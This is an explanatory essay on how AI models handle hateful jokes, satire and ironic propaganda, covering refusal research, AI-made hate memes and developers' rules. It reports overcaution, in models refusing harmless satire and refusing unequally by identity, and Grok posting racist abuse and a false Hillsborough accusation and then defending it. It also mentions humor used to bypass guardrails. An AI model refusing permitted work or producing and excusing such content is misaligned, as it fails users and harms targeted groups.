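Some models refuse to write hurtful jokes, but they do not refuse everyone equally. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 requests with blanks for the joke's teller and its target. Forty asked for something lighthearted or harmless, and forty asked the model to mock, attack or stereotype the target. They filled the blanks with 33 identities, covering characteristics such as race, religion, wealth and profession, and sent the requests to five models.

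Their measure, the asymmetric refusal rate, compares the two directions of a joke. If RR(A→B) is the share of requests a model refuses when A jokes about B, then:

ARR = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|

For example, four of the models refused an average of 71% of requests for a joke told by an American about a Chinese person, but only 41% of requests for a joke told by a Chinese person about an American. A response counted as a refusal if it did not supply the requested joke, even if it offered a gentler one. GPT-4o classified the responses, and a human annotator agreed with its classifications on 97% of a sample of 1,540.

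The next table shows some of the widest gaps, in percentage points. The models refused the joke described in the left column more often than the reverse.

| Joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied person about physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
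| White person about Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Software engineer about janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |
| Atheist about Jewish person | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

Kim and colleagues chose the pair with the widest gaps in each category, so typical gaps are smaller. The direction of the results does not seem to depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. When Llama-3-70B judged the same responses, the gap went in the same direction for 42 of 44 pairs, and the two exceptions had gaps close to zero.

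Grok 4's gaps were much smaller than the other models' for most pairs, though not for race. This doesn't necessarily make it fairer, because a model that writes every joke or refuses every joke has a gap of zero. Kim and colleagues included Grok because its developer had trained it with fewer restrictions, which probably explains much of the difference.

The speaker's identity mattered most when people joked about their own group. GPT-4o's refusal rate for jokes about fat people was 45 percentage points lower when the request described the speaker as fat than when it did not describe the speaker. Audiences often make the same allowance for self-deprecating comedians, but they can usually see the comedian, while a model normally has to rely on the user's description.

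### Judging the same joke differently

Refusal rates reflect both how a model judges a joke and whether it will write one. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues gave the models finished jokes and asked them to classify the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain. They kept the joke the same and swapped only the speaker and listener.

Some of the jokes mentioned no identity. The models still rated the intent as malicious 46% of the time when an able-bodied person told these jokes to a disabled person, compared with 21% when the roles were reversed. The figure was 52% when a wealthy person told them to a poor person, and 31% the other way around.

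The difference was usually larger when the joke disparaged a group neither person belonged to. The models called the intent malicious 73% of the time when a White person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, and 44% of the time when the Black person told it to the White person. They rarely chose "uncertain," although a single joke and two labels give little evidence of anyone's intentions.

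When judging people who told jokes about unrelated groups, Grok showed the largest difference of the five models between White and Black speakers. The researchers used a different version of Grok 4 for this test than for the refusal test, so the two results are not fully comparable. Still, they suggest that a model can write jokes for almost everyone and be unequal in how it judges the people who tell them.

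The models also replied to the joke as the listener. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each reply objected to possible bias or offense. The ratings were up to 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale when the speaker was privileged. Replies were usually most accepting when the speaker and listener were friends, so the models took some account of the situation.

### Unequal treatment or a rule against punching down?

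Kim and colleagues consider the refusals unfair because only the identities in the request differ. They think a model should treat a joke the same way in both directions, refusing it if it is malicious and writing it if it is harmless.

The same results could reflect a defensible rule against punching down. A joke about poor people's intelligence may add to the contempt they already face when they look for work or housing, while the same joke about the rich is unlikely to do them much harm. The experiments on prejudiced norm theory offer some support for treating targets differently, since disparaging jokes increased tolerance of prejudice against some groups but not others. Kim and colleagues accept that a joke's meaning depends on who tells it to whom, and do not want models to judge every speaker's intent in the same way.

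A rule against punching down can justify some of the gap but probably not all of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku received 80 requests in each direction for each pair of identities, so its gap of 67.5 points means it refused 54 more requests for jokes by the wealthy about the poor than the reverse. Only 40 of the 80 requests were malicious, so even if the model refused all of those in one direction and none in the other, at least 14 of the extra refusals must have been of requests for harmless humor. Some of those requests could still produce something condescending, such as a wealthy person's "harmless observation" about a poor person's spending habits, but a model that refuses many of them is blocking more than attacks.

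The judgments of intent are also hard to defend. If neither the speaker nor the listener is Chinese, swapping them doesn't change whom the joke belittles. A White speaker might have more power than a Black speaker to harm Chinese people, but that is a weak basis for calling one malicious and giving the other the benefit of the doubt.

Finally, such a rule requires a model to identify who has more power, which depends on where the joke is told. Four of the models refused 73% of Christians' jokes about Muslims and 60% of Muslims' jokes about Christians, though the requests did not say where the speaker lived. Refusing more jokes about Muslims makes sense in a country where Muslims are a small minority, but much less sense where Christians are.

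A refusal also doesn't show that the joke would have been harmful. When asked for a joke in which an Asian person attacks a White person for being stupid, one model told an old joke about a man who stares at a can of orange juice because the label says "concentrate." It refused when the identities were swapped, although the same joke would have worked just as well.

### AI-generated memes from 4chan

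People can also use image generators to make hateful jokes. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) studies AI images associated with /pol/, a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is known for extremist content. In threads on "memetic warfare," some of its users exchange images and advice on making them.

The researchers collected about 900 images from April to July 2024 and used a detector to find those probably made by AI. They identified 66 different AI images and described each by hand. Nineteen (28.8%) contained racist elements, 19 antisemitic content and six (9.1%) Nazi imagery. One imitated a Pixar film poster to mock Jewish families. Another showed Hitler in sunglasses and suspenders above the caption "You Mad?"

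These categories overlap, but at least 22 of the 66 images had none of the three kinds of content. Some were ordinary memes, such as one showing Pepe the Frog dressed as a knight. Pepe is a cartoon character who also appears in many far-right memes.

The percentages may not be typical of /pol/. More than 800 of the images came from a Twitter account called 4chan_AI_Terror, whose owner may have preferred shocking material, and only about 100 came from the board itself. Gaba and De Cristofaro argue that users can easily get around image generators' safeguards, but they did not test any generators or establish which one made each image. Some images may have come from models with no safeguards. The study shows that people were using AI to make hateful jokes in 2024, but not how often they did so or how often a safeguard failed.

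### Hateful jokes from commercial products

Commercial chatbots and video generators have also produced hateful jokes. *Using Humor to Bypass Safety Guardrails in Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) found that humorous wording could weaken refusals in several language models. In the best-documented recent case, though, users openly asked for something offensive.

In March 2026, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for "vulgar" comments. Elliott reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* that some of its public replies were racist rants about Islam and Hinduism. Other users wanted abuse about rival football clubs. One reply falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them. An inquest found in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed.

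When people objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok generated a defense that the post was an exaggerated response to a request for "vulgar football banter" and that football fans are not a protected group under British hate speech law. Even if the legal claim is correct, neither that nor calling the post "banter" excuses falsely accusing people who died.

Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026) relayed a Sky News report that X was urgently investigating offensive posts by Grok. Neither X nor xAI immediately commented. Many of the posts disappeared, but Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported on March 9 that others were still visible. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible."

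Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reported that some requests for "vulgar" comments were no longer getting a response, possibly because xAI had blocked certain terms. That would be a crude fix, because many vulgar jokes are harmless and users can ask for the same abuse without using that word.

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Sora 2, a video generator it released on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing and remixing clips. *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App* (Swindle, 2025) describes videos of a man in a kippah surrounded by money, including one in the style of the satirical cartoon *South Park*. In another clip, which had nearly 11,000 likes by October 17, a Hasidic man dives for a coin that two football players have tossed and runs off with it. *OpenAI's Sora 2 Used To Spread Holocaust Denial and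 Glorify Hitler*, by GPAHE, an advocacy group that tracks extremism, reports that antisemitic Sora clips on Instagram used the likeness of the YouTuber Jake Paul, some of them in posts with more than 380,000 likes.

That October, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter objected to how users were portraying him (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*). Blocking a named person is much easier than recognizing a stereotype, because the man diving for the coin is not a specific person. The pause also blocks respectful and satirical videos of King.

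A test by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, suggests that safeguards vary widely between products. Between August and October 2025, ADL analysts gave 50 hateful or extremist prompts to four video generators for *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. Sora 2 refused 30, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's Character-3 refused two and the original Sora refused none. All four made a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a weather-control machine, a reference to a conspiracy theory.

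Some of the resulting videos were cartoons, but the prompts did not ask for comedy, so the test can't show whether joking requests would have succeeded more often. Sora 2 may have led partly because the ADL had shared several of the prompts with OpenAI after testing an earlier version. All 50 prompts were objectionable, so a generator that refused every request, including those for harmless satire, would have received a perfect score.

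## What do AI developers' rules say about satire and propaganda?

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid hateful content and covert propaganda, and neither company's rule on hate makes an exception for jokes. Anthropic explicitly exempts satire only from its ban on deceptive impersonation. OpenAI relies more on examples, in which its model may mock a balding professor who asks to be mocked but may not help a user taunt a schoolmate for being gay. Both companies also treat needless refusals as mistakes. Their rules clearly cover sincere hate and friendly teasing, but offer little guidance on satire that a reader could take as sincere.

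### Rules for users and rules for models

Developers publish two kinds of rules. Usage policies govern what customers may do with a product, and customers who break them can lose access. The other kind describes how the model should behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution.

Someone can break a usage policy with jokes that a model has no reason to refuse. For example, a user could ask for ten harmless cartoons about potholes, then break the policy by posting them from fifty fake accounts to make a mayor look unpopular. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) makes a similar point about spam and scams, which are hard to prevent through the model's behavior because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. Conversely, a refusal doesn't mean that the user did anything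 wrong, as Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges about its automatic blocks.

Both companies revised their rules in the fall of 2026. Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on November 12 (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026), and OpenAI's took effect on November 20 (*Usage policies*, 2026). OpenAI also introduced a new Model Spec on October 29, organized around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI may have reworded or replaced some of the 2025 examples, but its approach to jokes has probably not changed much.

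The OpenAI column describes the October 2025 Spec, except for the last row, which describes the company's enforcement in August 2026. The Anthropic column describes the November 2026 policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Satire and parody | The rules on hate, extremism and abuse mention neither | Users may impersonate people in clearly disclosed satire or parody |
| Hateful jokes | The model must not demean protected groups | Users must not promote hateful behavior or discrimination |
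| Extremist praise | The model must not praise extremist agendas that promote violence | Users must not promote violent extremism |
| Political persuasion | The model may write for a broad audience, but must not manipulate a particular demographic group | Users may try to persuade people, but not with false or misleading information |
| Deceptive campaigns | The company bans accounts that run covert influence operations | Users must not hide a sponsor or run fake accounts |

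### Worked examples in the Model Spec

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model avoids insulting individuals by default, but users can override this by asking. In one example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast. The approved answer jokes that the professor can at least count the remaining hairs using set theory, while a flat refusal violates the Spec.

In another example, a user who likes to taunt a kid at school for being gay has run out of ideas. In the approved answer, the assistant declines to help and offers playful ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. The Spec forbids content that demeans people for traits such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. This rule has the Spec's highest level of authority, "root," which means neither users nor developers can override it.

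These two examples differ in both the trait and the target's consent, so they don't settle cases where only one differs. Suppose a user wants jokes about a colleague's baldness. Read literally, the Spec lets the user override the default against insults, even though the colleague hasn't consented. The user could still have broken OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the version then in force, by using the jokes to harass the colleague.

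In another pair of examples, about roommate advertisements, the model may write "no parents" but must leave out "no white people." The rule therefore protects groups based on the trait that defines them, whereas a rule against punching down would protect only disadvantaged groups.

The Spec is strictest about extremist groups that promote violence. If a user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS, the model must not write one, even with a disclaimer condemning the group. A recruiter could delete the disclaimer. By the same reasoning, calling the pamphlet a parody probably wouldn't make it acceptable if it could still recruit people. The approved answer explains how such pamphlets usually work, lists warning signs of radicalization and suggests ways to counter the message. OpenAI calls this style "safe completion" and adopted it for the Spec in September 2025, according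 to its *Model Release Notes*.

The model may quote hateful material to explain or criticize it. In one example, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites," along with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer identifies the quotation as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanizes people. It would be a violation to repeat the slogan and add only that it was common in the 1930s.

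This exception fits satire badly. It covers depictions of hate "from an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts. A satirist who speaks in a bigot's voice is critical but hardly objective, and labeling every quotation could ruin the joke. The Spec's rule on erotica and gore, by contrast, explicitly allows for artistic contexts. A model that applied the hate rule literally could refuse to write something like the "two buttons" meme, which doesn't openly condemn either of its slogans.

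Another exception lets the model translate, summarize or classify material that the user supplies, because someone who already has the material gains little from this help. OpenAI mentions content moderation as a legitimate use, so a reviewer who doesn't read Arabic could ask for a translation of a meme's caption. The model must not add hateful content of its own, so a user who pastes in racist jokes can't get new ones. But the exception also seems to let a propagandist have those jokes translated for a new audience.

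The 2025 Spec allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience but forbids political content designed to manipulate a particular demographic group. A user could ask for a funny speech urging the river town to build a bicycle lane, but the model should decline a version that plays on elderly widows' fear of Eastbankers. This rule concerns a joke's audience rather than the people it belittles, whom the hate rule covers.

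Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The same is true of some of the 2025 examples, such as a request for an ISIS recruitment pamphlet. A more useful example would be a comedian who asks for a sketch about an incompetent ISIS recruiter, because the recruiter's pitch has to sound enough like a real one to be funny.

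### Anthropic's exemption for disclosed satire

The disinformation section of Anthropic's Usage Policy bans impersonating real people or creating fake personas in order to mislead audiences about where content comes from, or to make people think they are talking to a human. The policy adds that this "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction." A comedy website can therefore use Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a mock speech by the prime minister, provided that readers can see it is a parody.

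Strictly speaking, the parody exemption adds little, because a clearly disclosed parody misleads nobody, so it wouldn't break the ban anyway. Its main benefit may be to make people, and any classifier that enforces the policy, less likely to treat every impression of a politician as deception.

Deadpan satire is harder to classify. The exemption doesn't cover it, but the ban applies only if the maker wants to mislead people. Jonathan Swift published *A Modest Proposal* anonymously and didn't label it as satire, though he presumably expected readers to see through the narrator eventually. If he were using Claude today, he would have to argue that he didn't want to mislead anyone.

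The exemption also doesn't cover the policy's other rules. The disinformation section separately bans misleading information about people and events, and another section bans false information about political candidates. Most satire is literally false, including the spoof notice about a form for requesting fewer forms. An obvious joke isn't misleading on a sensible reading, but the policy states this only in its rule on impersonation.

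Anthropic's policy also doesn't exempt satire from its rules on hate and violent extremism, or from a rule against cruel and abusive conduct that forbids users to "trivialize" graphic violence. A lot of black comedy trivializes violence. In *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, a knight who has lost both arms insists that it is only a flesh wound. A strict reader of the rule could object to that scene, though Anthropic surely doesn't mean to ban it.

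The policy forbids users from circumventing the guardrails of other platforms, a rule that could apply to ironic propaganda however funny it is. Someone who asks Claude to disguise a racist message as a joke to get it past Facebook's filters would break this rule. Taken literally, it also forbids a Chinese user from asking for a new way to mock Xi Jinping after Sina Weibo has blocked Winnie the Pooh. But the policy gives satirists some protection too, because it forbids using Claude to identify content for a government to censor.

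Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, discourages Claude from writing highly discriminatory jokes and from needlessly refusing to engage with fiction. If a novelist wants a dinner scene in which a bigoted uncle jokes about Eastbankers and his niece walks out, the warning about fiction is a good reason to write it. The warning about discriminatory jokes is a good reason to decline a request for fifty jokes about thieving Eastbankers with no story around them. Many requests fall between these two, and Claude has to judge how discriminatory the joke is and whether the story needs it.

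### Political messages and hidden sponsors

Anthropic used to restrict political content much more broadly. In August 2025, after users reported that the restrictions interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing, it narrowed them to uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. The November 2026 policy no longer has a separate item on targeting voters. A satirist who writes for one demographic group may therefore have more freedom under Anthropic's policy than under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, as long as the satire doesn't mislead or intimidate anyone.

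However, the 2026 policy has a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic said it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its earlier rules already prohibited this but were scattered across several sections. The new section forbids users from concealing the sponsor of a message meant to influence public opinion, or using fake personas to exaggerate how many people hold a view. It also forbids selling such campaigns as a service.

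If Explosive Media had used Claude to write its Lego-style cartoons for the Iranian government, hiding the government's role as customer would have broken Anthropic's policy, regardless of the jokes' content. The White House's altered photograph of a crying attorney had no hidden sponsor, but if someone had used Anthropic's products to make or spread it, it might still fall under the ban on misleading information about a person.

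Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its policy does not list which restrictions it is willing to change, so outsiders can't rule out that a government might negotiate more freedom to influence the public.

OpenAI also focuses on concealment. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing the "true identity or intentions" of the people behind them. The company had banned accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The group's website contained copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia.

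The word "intentions" makes this definition broad enough to cover some ironic propaganda. An extremist may post hateful jokes under his own name and hide only the fact that he means them. The operators in the Russian case, however, disguised where they came from. Investigators can establish that from evidence such as account records, but it is much harder to prove that someone means his jokes.

### Cases the rules leave open

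Satire that follows the rules can still mislead people if someone reposts it without the disclosure, as Elon Musk did when he shared Christopher Kohls's mock Kamala Harris advertisement without the word "parody" from its title. If Kohls had written the script with Claude, he could reasonably have claimed Anthropic's exemption. Musk would not have broken Anthropic's policy merely by reposting the video, because the policy applies to people who use Anthropic's products. The policy doesn't define "clearly disclosed," so it is unclear whether a word in the title is enough or the disclosure has to be in the video itself.

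The rules are also unclear about people who want jokes about their own group. Suppose a comedian who uses a wheelchair asks for a roast about it. The balding professor's example suggests that the model should agree, since the comedian is the target and asked for it. But disability is a protected trait under OpenAI's root rule, which has no exception for consent. The model could try to joke about narrow doorways and overly helpful strangers without demeaning disabled people, but that isn't quite the roast the comedian requested. An exception for members of a group would also be easy to abuse, because the model usually can't check who is asking.

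Ironic praise of extremists is another problem, because OpenAI's Spec bans content that "praises" violent extremist agendas without explaining whether this refers to the words or to the attitude behind them. A comedian might write that ISIS has an excellent pension plan, since no member has ever complained about it in old age. The words are praise, but the joke is that its members die young. If the ban applies to the words, the model has to refuse this joke even though it makes ISIS look ridiculous. Applying the ban to the attitude instead requires the model to recognize irony, which extremists can imitate.

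The pamphlet example gives only limited guidance on satire. A pamphlet with a disclaimer still contains a complete argument for joining ISIS and the pension joke doesn't, but some satire falls between them. For example, a mock recruitment poster might exaggerate ISIS's promises only slightly, and Poe's law predicts that some readers would take it seriously.

### Do models follow the rules?

Developers' written rules describe how they want their models to behave, but models often don't fully follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow its Model Spec.

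Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *SpecEval*, an audit of 16 models from six developers. They broke the developers' published rules into more than 100 statements about behavior and generated requests to test each one. They then used each developer's own models to judge whether its models' responses followed its rules, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

Using a developer's own models as judges sets a minimum standard, since a company's models should at least follow its rules as judged by its other models. But two models from the same company may miss the same violations. If both classify a joke about thieving Eastbankers as harmless, the judge will approve it. The Spec counts both writing hateful jokes and refusing harmless ones as violations, so an overall compliance rate doesn't show which of the two a model did.

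The refusals that Kim and colleagues measured also suggest, less directly, that a model's behavior can differ from its developer's rules. GPT-4o's refusals depended on the target's race, although OpenAI's Spec protects people of any race from demeaning content. They also depended on the target's wealth, which the Spec doesn't name as a protected trait. The study wasn't an audit of the Spec, and GPT-4o is older than the Spec's October 2025 version, so the mismatch may not persist in newer models.

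Developers also test their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% on a test of political even-handedness. It published its method and data so that others could repeat the test, and was working with three outside organizations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. A high score is reassuring about political bias but is weak evidence of how a model handles satire, because a model can be even-handed by refusing jokes about both parties.

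Any such result also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI revised its Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so an audit may describe a model and rules that the company has since replaced.

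## How should a language model answer a request for ironic propaganda?

A language model should help with most satire, including satire that is harsh or in poor taste. It should decline when the joke conveys a hateful claim, could trick people into a serious mistake, or helps one person pose as many. Developers' rules settle the clearest cases and leave the model to judge the rest, often using only the user's description. Five questions can make its judgment more consistent, although each fails on some jokes.

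### The case for helping freely

Satire lets people criticize the powerful in a form that others want to read. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) points out that a model's refusal to write it can affect many products, because many companies build on the same few models. If one of those models won't mock a president, the writing apps and chatbots that depend on it may not either.

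Refusals also frustrate professional comedians. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024), 20 of them spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard in 2023 and then discussed the experience. One woman asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about fostering a respectful and inclusive environment, while another participant asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one. A comedian who writes dark material said the model stopped producing anything, apparently because it had flagged a suicide risk.

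Participants argued that writers can moderate themselves. Comedians routinely write lines that turn out to be offensive or unfunny and throw them away. A refusal interrupts that process before they have a line to judge.

These complaints concern old models, and the participants were all people who already used AI in their work. Many also found the jokes bland, and one compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist." But comedians still run into refusals. *Refusal is Not Safety!* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 stand-up comedians and found that 31% of those who used AI (11 of 35, going by the percentages) had met a safety refusal, most of them only occasionally. Those who had met one were keener than the others to use AI more in future, so the refusals had not driven them away. Neither study shows how many of the requests were harmless.

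Refusing also achieves little if the user has easy alternatives. Extremists wrote hateful jokes long before language models existed, and a user can try another model or write the joke himself. A comedian has the same alternatives, so refusing him also does less harm. The argument that refusing achieves little is weakest for bulk work, because few people have the patience to write fifty sarcastic posts about Eastbank in fifty different voices.

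### The case for caution

A model can write fifty propaganda posts for one town in a minute or two, then fifty more for the next. That speed is a good reason to be careful with requests that involve fake accounts or mass posting, but it doesn't justify refusing to write a single joke, because most people who ask for one don't want to mass-produce them.

Deniability is harder to deal with because propagandists and honest satirists can both call their work satire. A model that wrote anything given that label would help propagandists, while one that distrusted it would turn away the satirists it most ought to help. The model should therefore give the label little weight either way and consider what effect the text would have once somebody posted it.

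Readers may also miss the irony. Almost any satire will fool somebody, so a model should consider how many people are likely to misread the joke and what they would do as a result.

Mirowski and colleagues mostly favor giving comedians more freedom, but they raise another objection. Comedians can get away with offensive language partly because they answer to their audiences and may belong to the group they joke about. Neither is true of an AI model. One participant thought that artists were responsible for what they did with the material. That works for a comedian who performs under her own name, but not for an anonymous account. The researchers also exclude comedy that spreads hateful stereotypes from their argument. Their study therefore supports trusting comedians with offensive material, but it doesn't support having a model write hateful material whenever a user describes it as comedy.

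The balance between these arguments depends on who sends a given kind of request and what a refusal would change. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a monologue in the voice of a bigoted uncle, and ten of them want to post it in earnest. If a refusal stops half of the ten, refusing everyone prevents five hateful posts and turns away 990 people with legitimate reasons, or 198 for each post prevented.

Now suppose 1,000 people ask for fifty comments from invented residents, and 900 of them plan to deceive the public. If a refusal again stops half, refusing everyone prevents 450 deceptive campaigns and turns away 100 people with legitimate reasons, fewer than one for every four campaigns prevented. These invented numbers show why a model can reasonably trust the first group and not the second, even though it can't check anyone's story.

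### Five questions a model can ask

The model should check what claim or call to action remains when the joke is removed. This test detects prejudice presented as a joke. Without the joke, the Eastbank post claims that Eastbankers steal bicycles. The model has to identify what the author wants readers to believe, which may differ from the literal words. For example, a model that read Swift's *A Modest Proposal* literally would wrongly conclude that he was recommending cannibalism.

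The question fails when a text supports two readings, as the Eastbank joke does when a critic of the town's bigots posts it. It can also fail if the model paraphrases too politely. Cui and colleagues compared jokes with versions intended to keep the meaning without the humor, and the plain versions came out as less harmful. A bland summary can lose an insult that lies in the choice of words or the comparison.

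*Is the target someone's conduct or a protected trait?* A joke about a minister's broken promises is fair criticism, while a joke about the minister's ethnicity usually isn't. The question separates much political satire from hate, but a model can apply it too crudely. A monologue about Asian women mentions protected traits but doesn't necessarily attack anyone for them. Stealing bicycles is conduct, but a joke about everyone in Eastbank stealing them attacks the group. A cartoon can target both conduct and a trait by criticizing a politician's decisions through a stereotype about her sex. A joke can also be cruel without involving a protected trait, as when it is meant to humiliate a bald colleague.

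The model should consider how likely readers are to take the piece literally, how much harm that would do, and whether a correction could arrive in time. Believing a spoof notice about a form for requesting fewer forms would probably lead to a confused phone call at worst, while a false evacuation order could get people hurt.

Asking how a literal reader would react also helps with violent satire, which models seem to treat as a single category. The Oversight Board tested ten models in March 2026 and found that they refused more than 90% of requests either to justify violence against leaders and institutions or to write a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing" it. A limerick in which a president gets a pie in the face depicts violence but is unlikely to move a literal reader to commit any. Because the prompt didn't separate depicting violence from endorsing it, we can't tell from the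 figure how many refusals were mistakes. Asking about literal readers also won't catch hateful jokes that everyone understands.

*Will authorship, sponsorship or scale be concealed?* Harmless jokes can become deceptive when a government secretly pays for them or one person posts them from fifty accounts. A model can notice this only if the user mentions it or the request reveals it, as a list of invented names and neighborhoods would. Concealment isn't always wrong. A satirist in a dictatorship may have to publish anonymously to avoid arrest, and this doesn't mislead readers about how many people agree with him. Asking about concealment also doesn't help when a bigot signs his work.

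A model that mocks one party's candidate should be willing to mock the other's for similar conduct. The Oversight Board's experiment shows why this needs checking. The Board asked the ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the five places where authorities seldom or never punish such criticism, and 34% of requests about the five where authorities actively punish it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump but refused all five against Xi Jinping, saying in one refusal that it couldn't criticize him "or any other political leader" in a protest context.

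These averages combine flyers with limericks, and models generally refused flyers more often, so the results for satire alone would be less dramatic. The report's text also contradicts one of its tables on several individual models, so the averages are safer to use than any ranking. Some of the refusals may be meant to protect the user, since a flyer against the king is more dangerous to carry in Bangkok than in London. But the requests came from Australia, and a model worried about the user could write the flyer and add a warning.

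The swap question tests only consistency, so a model that writes hateful jokes for everybody would pass it. It also works better for rival parties than for groups with unequal power, where a rule against punching down can justify some difference in treatment.

### Seven requests

One bad answer can outweigh four good ones, so the questions don't produce a score. This table gives a recommended response to each request and a detail that could change it.

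| Request | Answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A Swift-style essay against a minister's policy | Help | The user wants to present it as the minister's leaked plan |
| An extremist's speech in a film that exposes the extremist | Help in part | The user drops the film and wants only the speech |
| Joking captions that deny the Holocaust | Decline | The captions ridicule deniers instead |
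| Fifty comic posts for accounts posing as local voters | Decline | The posts will appear under the campaign's own name |
| A fake voting date with no label | Decline | The date is impossible, such as February 30 |
| A rewording to get a hateful joke past moderation | Decline | The joke is harmless and a filter removed it by mistake |
| A cartoon with a disclosed government sponsor | Help | The cartoon demeans an ethnic or religious group |

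The essay is the easiest case. Suppose the minister plans to close rural clinics, and the narrator, a sober economist, recommends that villagers schedule their heart attacks for market day, when there is a bus. The essay's intended meaning is a criticism of the closures, and a reader who misses the joke will be baffled but unharmed. The model should write it in a deadpan tone, and should write the same kind of essay about a minister from any party. It can suggest labeling the essay as satire but shouldn't insist, because much of the joke depends on the tone.

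A film may need a villain whose appeal the audience can understand, but someone could cut a rousing speech out of the script and use it as propaganda. The model also can't confirm that the film exists. It can write the speech as part of a scene in which hecklers interrupt, the speaker contradicts himself and a follower begins to have doubts. It should leave out anything that would help a real group recruit. In *The Great Dictator* (1940), Charlie Chaplin had his Hitler figure rant in mock German, which ridiculed the performance without giving anyone a usable speech. Directors who want a convincing monologue with no interruptions will have to write it themselves.

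The Holocaust captions are unacceptable for their content alone. Without the joke, they deny a documented genocide and insult its Jewish victims, and adding a signature or a satire label doesn't change that. If the user claims to be parodying deniers, as the person who posted the Squidward meme did, the model can offer captions that make the denier the butt of the joke, perhaps by having him contradict himself as in the "two buttons" meme. That gives a genuine satirist something to use without supplying Holocaust denial to someone who wanted it.

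By contrast, the fifty posts may contain nothing objectionable, but readers would mistake the fifty accounts for fifty neighbors, as the user intends. The model should decline however good the cause is, and offer to write posts that the campaign can publish openly. If the user comes back and asks for fifty harmless jokes without mentioning the accounts, the model shouldn't refuse on suspicion. A platform that can see the accounts can better catch the deception.

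Telling the other party's supporters to vote on the wrong day is an old joke that most people will recognize, but someone who doesn't may miss the election, which can't be undone. Labeling the post as a joke would reduce the danger, but people who copy it may leave the label out. A model could use an impossible date instead, which keeps most of the joke and can't send anyone to the polls on the wrong day.

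In the moderation case, a user's wish to get around a filter shouldn't by itself decide whether the model helps. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal," in which models decline to help people evade rules regardless of whether the rules are just. A Chinese user who wants to mock Xi has a good reason to evade the censors. The user in the table, by contrast, wants reviewers to miss an insult that sympathetic readers will understand. When a filter has removed a comedian's harmless joke, the comedian needs the opposite kind of help, a version that makes the joke's target clearer.

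The government cartoon avoids the main objection to covert propaganda, because viewers know who paid for it. The model should help, and suggest putting the sponsor's name inside the picture so that copies are more likely to keep it. The model must still check the content for hate, which a sponsor's name doesn't excuse. If models refused governments that disclosed their role, officials would have another reason to hide it, though some people may still dislike an AI model joking on behalf of a government at all.

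### How to decline

A good refusal states plainly what the model won't write, gives a short reason and offers something it will write, which takes two sentences in the voting date example.

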